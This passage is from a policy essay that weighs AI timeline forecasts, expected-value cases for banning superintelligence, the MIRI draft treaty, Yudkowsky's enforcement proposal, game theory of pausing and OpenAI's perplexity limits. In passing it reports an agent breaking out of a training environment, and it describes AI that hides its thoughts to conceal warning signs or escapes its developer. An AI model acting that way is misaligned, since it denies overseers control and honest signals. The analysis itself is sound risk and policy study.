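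The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more conservative. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
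|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
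| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

Different milestones often make AI forecasts look further apart than they are, but here they make the gap more puzzling. The group with the harder milestone, beating top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals, expects it decades sooner. The panel answered about half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now. But one heavily redacted report is unlikely to move their forecasts all the way to 2027.

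Recent progress supports the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although it had by then switched to a new and harder set of tasks.

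Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a serious case that the popular charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes with 80% success, the extrapolations gave lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than a hundred. The gap also widened between June and October. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read an arrival date off a benchmark. It bears less directly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which concerns how fast a company's models are improving rather than how long a task they can finish alone.

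### What a shorter timeline changes

An earlier expected date for advanced AI does not by itself make a catastrophe more probable. Suppose that advanced AI will certainly arrive at some point and that, whenever it does, it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the chance that it arrives within ten years rises from 30% to 80%, the risk over those ten years rises from 3% to 8%, but the total p(doom) stays at 10%. The case for a ten-year policy is then stronger, because nearly three times as much risk falls within the period it covers.

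An earlier arrival date raises the total probability of catastrophe only if AI that arrives early is also more dangerous, which is a separate empirical claim. The usual argument for it is that safety research takes time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal its training recipe. If they are right about 2027, safety researchers have about a year to solve problems they have not solved in the past decade.

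Legislators would have just as little time. If Congress took two years to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Act would become law after the forecast date, and the new department would still have to hire its staff. An early date also leaves fewer chances for a warning, such as an accident that alarms governments but falls short of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, so people would have to align the AI correctly on the first critical try. This makes a warning more important for AI than for most technologies.

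If advanced AI arrives later, researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and a future government can write better rules. The threshold for the Act's pause, for example, is a fixed amount of training computation. Nobody knows what a system trained with that much computation will be able to do in 2050, so a law written now for that year would probably use the wrong threshold. A later date doesn't guarantee this progress, because someone still has to fund the research. Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, a loss that the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes in his model of the best time to launch superintelligence.

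### Is the danger too distant to matter?

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who make this objection can accept that the danger is possible. They can still argue that it is so far off that anything done today would be wasted, and that people nearer the time will know what to do.

The objection is not very strong as a claim about importance. Most people alive today can expect to be alive in 2050, the panel's median date, so extinction in that year would matter even to someone who doesn't care about future generations. The claim that early action is wasted is stronger, but it requires near-certainty that advanced AI won't come soon, which a median of 2050 doesn't provide. Someone with that median could still think there is a 10% chance of advanced AI within five years. If such an AI had a 10% chance of promptly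 killing everyone, the five-year risk would be 1%, or 80 million expected deaths.

Few forecasters can now offer the necessary certainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of experts it examined had shortened their estimates in recent years. It also judged none of the forecasts especially reliable and concluded that they neither rule in nor rule out an early arrival. That is reason enough not to ignore the danger, but it is far from showing that AI will arrive in 2027. The objection still has some force against measures that would be hard to undo. A forecast that moved sharply between August and November could move back, so it is a poor basis for a ban that lasts decades.

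### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Someone who takes the danger seriously might still prefer to wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, and governments do nothing, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. Doing nothing therefore carries a 10% risk of extinction. Suppose also that a timely ban eliminates this risk, and that a government that waits will get decisive evidence in time in 70% of the cases where AI is dangerous and will never get a false alarm.

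If the government waits, people die only if AI is dangerous (20%), the evidence comes too late (30%) and the catastrophe then happens (50%), a combined probability of 3%. The government bans AI only if AI is dangerous and the evidence comes in time, which happens in 14% of cases (70% of 20%). Banning AI immediately removes the 3% risk but also imposes the ban in the other 86% of cases, and in most of those AI was never dangerous.

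The three points are worth 240 million expected lives. An immediate ban is better than waiting if 86% of the loss it causes is less than that, that is, if the total loss is below about 280 million lives or their equivalent. Compared with doing nothing, the same ban would be justified at a loss of up to 800 million lives. An advocate who compares the ban only with doing nothing therefore makes it look justified at almost three times the loss.

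The expected date of advanced AI mainly affects the 70% in this calculation, because evidence has less time to arrive if AI comes soon. Only that number changes in the table.

| Chance that evidence comes in time, if AI is dangerous | Risk left by waiting | Chance of eventually imposing a ban | An immediate ban is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 98 million lives |
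| 70% | 3% | 14% | 279 million lives |
| 30% | 7% | 6% | 596 million lives |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 800 million lives |

To act in time, a government has to see the evidence, believe it, pass a law and enforce it before the dangerous system exists. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that the first two steps may be difficult, since the company withheld most of the key evidence from the public and even the researchers who saw it were unsure what it meant.

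In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the risk of extinction at 50%, but he does not mean the figure to be precise. He chose it because several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants a pause now. Those years are the period for decisions, and the deaths could come later, so it would be wrong to convert his 50% into a yearly risk over that period.

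Irving's reasoning rests partly on the skills a dangerous AI would need, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. Irving considers these very close to what companies already train for. Concealment makes waiting especially risky, because an AI that can hide its thoughts can also hide the warning signs. In an interview that Reed summarizes, Irving allowed that progress could instead take 10 to 20 years, and hoped that it would. But the evidence that companies' safety methods work comes entirely from models still below human level in important respects, so it may not carry over to superintelligence.

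Irving is probably right that the basic disputes will outlast the time available, but a government doesn't need them resolved to make a decision. In the example above, if no more evidence were coming, a ban as harmful as the loss of a billion lives would be worth imposing once the chance that AI is dangerous exceeded 25%. Evidence that raised this chance from 20% to 30% would therefore change the decision, even though it would be far from settling whether AI is dangerous.

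The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman derive a more gradual policy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may turn out to cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as the fear of disaster recedes. They also find that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

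Their model supports caution about spreading AI through the economy, but this falls short of supporting a ban on building it. If the exposure comes from adoption, a country can limit the damage by keeping AI out of most industries while it learns more about the technology. That would not help against a system that escapes from its developer's laboratory. The benefit of going slowly in the model comes from learning, so much of it would also be lost if Irving's pessimism about evidence is justified. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), the points on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree include whether people can recover from failures and how fast AI will improve.

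In general, the prospect of better evidence is a reason to postpone whichever step is harder to reverse. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks that step is clearly building the AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time because people won't forget about AI if it is so valuable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), a blogger who writes as wolajacy argues that a pause is harder to reverse, because progress depends on huge investment and investors may not come back once the momentum is broken. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving in the long run, which would make it cheaper to start again. That suggests a long delay rather than a permanent loss, though even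 a long delay could make an immediate ban more harmful than the table allows for.

A government can also improve its chance of acting in time while it waits. It could require companies to share the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, or negotiate a treaty that takes effect only when certain warning signs appear. If these steps raised that chance from 30% to 70%, the risk left by waiting would fall from 7% to 3%, saving 320 million lives in expectation. In this example, the government would still never ban a safe AI.

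## Whether a ban would lower the risk

A 20% chance of extinction is a reason to ban superintelligence only if a ban would make extinction less likely. A ban could lower a high risk only slightly, or raise it by creating more danger than it removes.

Suppose a ban halves the risk that AI causes human extinction but also adds 2 percentage points of extinction risk. The added risk could come from some developers continuing in secret with fewer precautions, or from losing the protection AI would have given against other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic.

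| Risk without the ban | Risk removed | Risk added | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| 4% | 2 points | 2 points | None |
| 2% | 1 point | 2 points | Minus 1 point |

At a starting risk of 20%, the ban saves an expected 640 million lives. At 2%, it causes an expected 80 million more deaths than it prevents, even if it requires no money and restricts no one's liberty. How well the ban works matters as much as the starting risk. If it removed only a tenth of a 20% risk, the side effects would cancel the gain.

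The loss at 2% also depends on where the added risk comes from. If AI is a tenth as dangerous, a secret AI project probably is too, so the 2 points it adds would shrink to 0.2 and the ban would still lower the risk by 0.8 points. The danger from an engineered pandemic would not shrink. Someone with a low p(doom) who thinks a ban would backfire therefore has a better argument if they point to the loss of AI's protection against such threats than if they point to secret development.

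### The 2025 draft treaty

The most developed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto over its decisions. The coalition would try to bring in every other country, because a partial halt would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

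The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. This limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

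The treaty would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so an illegal training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory.

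The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea but think is unavoidable. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then build it without monitoring. A single invention can equal years of such progress. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would still allow AI for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview them.

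If a country were openly building superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on chip exports. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. The halt could last decades. One condition for lifting it might be that alignment researchers have reliably solved the problems in their field for years.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, though they admit that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their main argument, that nobody should accept even a 10% chance of extinction, concerns the size of the danger. A government would still need to know how much of that risk would remain under the treaty. Scher and colleagues come closest to answering this when they discuss a shorter halt of about five years, which they think might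 reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

### Force as a last resort

In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state plainly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

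In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky specifies that states would attack data centers with conventional weapons after diplomacy has failed, and he defends the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Some of his opponents have misrepresented his position as a proposal to drop nuclear weapons on data centers, but the nuclear risk he meant was that the other country might retaliate with them. He rejects attacks by individuals, partly because they wouldn't work, since if someone stopped one company, the others would buy its share of the chips and carry on.

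His example is North Korea, which probably has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he thinks other countries should warn it to shut the center down and destroy the center if it refused. He doubts North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since it would lose the war that followed. He wants the threat to be public because wars have started when one country failed to see what another would fight over.

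The danger of war matters much more if the risk from AI is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coalition has to bomb a data center, and a 5% chance that the bombing starts a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll from war is then five million, far less than the 640 million lives the ban would be expected to save if the starting risk is 20%. But if the starting risk is 0.12%, a ban that halves it would save only 4.8 million, so the danger of war alone would cancel the benefit. Whether a state may kill people to enforce a ban is a separate, moral question.

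### Would rival states choose to pause?

Force would matter less if states wanted to stop anyway. Critics of a ban usually assume they don't. They reason that each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad a government thinks losing control of AI would be.

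In one model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and one may be ahead. Each either races or pauses to make its system safe, and then one of them wins. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. If its rival pauses, a state can improve its chance of winning by racing.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe costs it C. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if it is 0, losing is as good as winning. L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. A state prefers to pause in these cases:

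- If its rival pauses: C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1
- If its rival races: C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

B is 0.15 divided by σ, where σ represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, so B is 1.5 when σ is 0.1. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, L is 0.5 and W is 1. Each state then pauses if C is at least about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or about 8.9 when its rival races. The table compares this with a case where one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause or both race.

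| Position | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | C above 8.9 |
| One state well ahead | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and its rival races | C above 3.6 |

A treaty with inspections would help most when the states are level and C is between 1.6 and 8.9. In that range, both would rather pause together than race, and inspections would give each a reason to believe the other has paused. Inspections alone would do much less if one state is well ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, because the trailing state would gain from racing even if it were certain the leader had paused.

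A smaller prize, W, makes pausing more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, σ, also makes pausing more attractive, because racing then does less to secure a win. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' perceived cost of catastrophe, C, is rising. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are good evidence that people are worried, but they don't show that C is near a threshold. C is also measured relative to the value of winning, so a government that grows more afraid of AI but also more eager to beat its rival may be no closer to pausing. President Trump's talk of a race with China suggests that at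 least one of the two governments still values winning highly.

The probability of catastrophe still matters in the model. The 15% figure determines both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is, so the model can't represent a government that considers racing fast and almost safe. If racing keeps its speed advantage but carries only a 1% risk, one threshold for two evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to about 38, and the other from 8.9 to about 171.

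The model also can't be used to show that a pause would lower the risk, because it assumes that pausing removes the risk completely. It also assumes that one of the two states ends up with safe superintelligence even when both pause. That assumption fits a temporary pause for safety work better than a treaty that bans building superintelligence for decades. A government that expects to give up superintelligence altogether has less reason to join. A pause would probably also be harder with more countries, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge.

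### How a pause could backfire

Some governments may sign a treaty and then cheat. Advocates of a ban reply that advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky adds that many people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop nuclear weapons from spreading everywhere. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A ban with the same record would fail by that standard, although it might buy valuable time.

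Scher and colleagues' treaty also lets people keep their AI chips, so a government that openly left the coalition could start a large training run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would leave plenty of time to intervene, since rebuilding might take a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option and rely on inspections and the will to enforce them.

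A pause could also move the work to less careful developers. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". AI companies describe the same problem in competing with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

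Advocates of a treaty largely agree, which is why they want it to cover every country. Yudkowsky told politicians who were considering a national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. The objection is much stronger against a national law than against a global treaty. A US ban might gain six months and then leave a company outside American law in the lead. Whether that company would be less careful is a separate empirical question.

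Other critics fear that a ban would concentrate power. Governments would have to watch computing centers and track researchers, possibly for decades, and two of them would hold vetoes over the system. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because without a ban perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that a ban would demand little of ordinary people, because it would prohibit things they wouldn't do anyway, such as smuggling chips and building an illegal data center.

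The comparison with those one to ten people is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. It is less persuasive if superintelligence is 50 years away, because the surveillance would start decades before the danger it prevents. A tyranny that used these powers permanently could itself be an existential catastrophe, so the calculation should include its probability among the risks a ban adds.

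A ban could also delay defenses, such as AI that finds security flaws before criminals do or speeds up vaccine design. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers will sometimes have the advantage, and may have it at first even where defenders eventually win. They are probably right that defense alone is not enough, but that doesn't show that losing some defenses would be harmless. Their exemption for narrow applications would preserve only the defenses that don't need more capable general AI.

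The same problem affects safety research. Some people hope that AI will soon do most of the work of aligning its successors, which a long ban would rule out. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because a weak AI may not solve the problem and any AI strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. But under the treaty, researchers would have to practice mostly on models no more advanced than today's. Geoffrey Irving worries that evidence from weaker models may not carry over to superintelligence, and this worry would also apply to the track record that is supposed to end the ban.

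### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed a milder restraint in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each one. They also say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

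Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

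| | Draft treaty | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Countries, led by the United States and China | AI companies |
| What it limits | Training computation, chips and research | Perplexity, possibly with other measures |
| Where the limit is | 10^24 operations | Undecided |
| When it loosens | After years of success in alignment research, among other conditions | As safeguards and human abilities improve |
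| Who checks | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Undecided |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions and export controls, then disruption of the project | Undecided |

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) concludes that it amounts to no limits at all. This is a little harsh, because companies do sometimes hold back even when it sets them behind. OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a training environment, and that it lost ground to competitors by doing so. But until someone puts a number on the first limit, nobody can tell whether a company has broken it.

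Perplexity would often reveal when a better algorithm has produced a stronger model with the same amount of computation, which the treaty's count of operations would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point. However, OpenAI proposes to measure perplexity after a model's initial training on text, and much of a model's skill at science and programming comes from later reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a limit on perplexity would miss these gains, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures.

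Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones. If this carries over to the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. At half speed, a dangerous system that was two years away would take four. The delay lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to make the system safer.

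OpenAI's proposal would also have much smaller side effects than a treaty, because it needs no airstrikes and no search for the world's chips. If it removed a tenth of the risk and added none, it would lower a starting risk of 20% by 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for the ban in the example. It would lower a starting risk of 2% by 0.2 points, while the ban would raise it by 1 point. The ban's advantage therefore depends on the starting risk as well as on its effectiveness.

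### Which disputes evidence could settle

Tests could resolve much of the disagreement about evasion. A government could hide computing clusters on its own territory and ask inspectors to find them. Suppose somebody has a 10% chance of starting a secret project under a ban, and a project the inspectors miss has a 40% chance of causing extinction. If inspectors find half of such projects in time, secret projects add 2 percentage points of risk, as in the worked example. If they find 90%, secret projects add only 0.4 points, and a ban lowers a starting risk of 20% by 9.6 points instead of 8.

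Several other disputes depend on things researchers can measure now. They can track how fast algorithms reduce the need for computation, which determines how soon the treaty's thresholds become obsolete. They can also compare the best American and Chinese models to see how much time a national pause would gain. OpenAI and Anthropic could repeat Ivanov's analysis with their own data. Governments could study whether new AI models help attackers or defenders more, at least in computer security, where both leave records, to judge how much protection a ban would give up.

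Whether rival states would comply is harder to predict, because governments have reasons to hide their intentions. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A country that refuses even to disclose its large computing centers would probably not accept inspectors later, and other countries would learn this before giving up much.

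No one can currently test whether a 20-year halt would be long enough to solve alignment, or whether the surveillance needed to enforce it would end in tyranny. Some past emergency powers lasted and others lapsed, but none involved a technology like this. How bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction is a moral question that better inspections would not answer.

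## What probability is enough if only living people count

Many people who argue for drastic AI policy are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future, including on people not yet born, are a leading moral concern. Most voters are not longtermists, so a democratic government will find it hard to act on the argument if it depends on longtermism.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argued that longtermism is rarely needed to justify preventing existential catastrophes. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In his view, such an AI, if dangerous, might kill most of his readers and everyone they know, so they can want to prevent that without caring about the year 30,000.

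Alexander allowed that longtermists and people who count only the living might sometimes choose differently. Longtermists might fund a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries. The two groups might also disagree about whether to lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would prefer the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also keep future generations from existing. Alexander said he had to invent the guaranteed escape from poverty to make the two views disagree, and that such choices almost never come up.

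The two views may disagree more often about AI policy, because they can disagree whenever a policy harms living people about as much as it helps them. A long ban could easily do that by delaying medicines. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger for measures that do little harm than for a ban.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, replied to Alexander that any agreement between the two groups is "very fragile". People who care only about the present generation might decide that AI's benefits to them justify a small risk, and then want to speed up its development. Whether the agreement holds depends on how much a reduction in risk is worth to people alive today.

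### The value of a statistical life

Governments price small changes in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would die on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

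Economists estimate these amounts by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they get for dangerous jobs or how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. The current American figure for the value of a statistical life, from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million in 2025 terms. Most of the calculations about AI use a round $10 million. At that value, lowering an American's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

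The method is standard, but it involves moral judgments. It depends on what people can afford, so a life in a poorer country gets a lower value. Regulators also disagree about whose lives should count for more. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the figure for children, and the economist Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for this, according to the Federal Register (2026).

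The figure is also less reliable for large risks. Economists estimate it from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Scaling it up implies that an average American would pay a million dollars to avoid a 10% risk of death, but most people don't have a million dollars.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. Such a catastrophe would kill more than half of the world's population, so an American's risk of dying in one is about 1% over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ord's 10%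 is for existential catastrophe, which could leave many people alive, so the AI part of the estimate may be too high.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The 0.1 points is their judgment rather than an estimate derived from data. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that might, for all we know, be ours, and they think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them.

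The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

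The benefit comes to about $1,960 per American, against a cost of about $1,210. About 80% of the benefit, or $1,570 per person, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they count. These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

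If we assume that the package always removes the same share of the risk, we can calculate the lowest combined risk at which it breaks even. That risk is 1.1% over the decade under the cautious assumptions and 0.09% under the more realistic ones.

However, Shulman and Thornley's package includes only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list. Most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. The calculation is a good argument for funding AI safety research, which would need to achieve very little to justify $10 billion, but we can't infer much from it about more expensive AI policies.

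Passing a government's test also doesn't make the package the cheapest way to save lives. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or at most $80,000 per life if we count lives worldwide. The best charities can save a life for about $4,300, based on Alexander's figures. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) gives an optimistic estimate of $375 per life for work on AI risk, but a comment on that essay suggests that spending after the first billion dollars would be 10 to 100 times less effective, which would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. A donor who counts only living people might therefore prefer malaria nets, even if the US government should fund AI safety.

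Shulman and Thornley also give some weight to future generations. People will pay for things that don't benefit them, and US agencies have sometimes counted this. The Justice Department, for example, considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Future people would then count as much as living citizens want them to. Shulman and Thornley prefer this to a policy based on longtermism, which they think would demand too much of the living.

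### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI if its people care only about themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

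In his model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which is spending that makes extinction less likely. Extinction either happens at the end of the first period or doesn't happen at all. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

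u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the gain from spending that dollar, which equals the fall in risk multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If the right side is larger, spending more is worthwhile. As spending rises, the person gives up consumption that matters more and each dollar removes less risk, so the two sides eventually become equal.

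Jones's baseline values are as follows:

- Without mitigation, the risk of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, or 180 times a year's consumption. This falls to about 120 times after ten years of aging and a discount of 1% a year.
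- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level falls to 8.3%. If the danger is five years away instead of ten, it rises to 16.9%. Counting one future generation the same size as today's population raises it to 29.5%.

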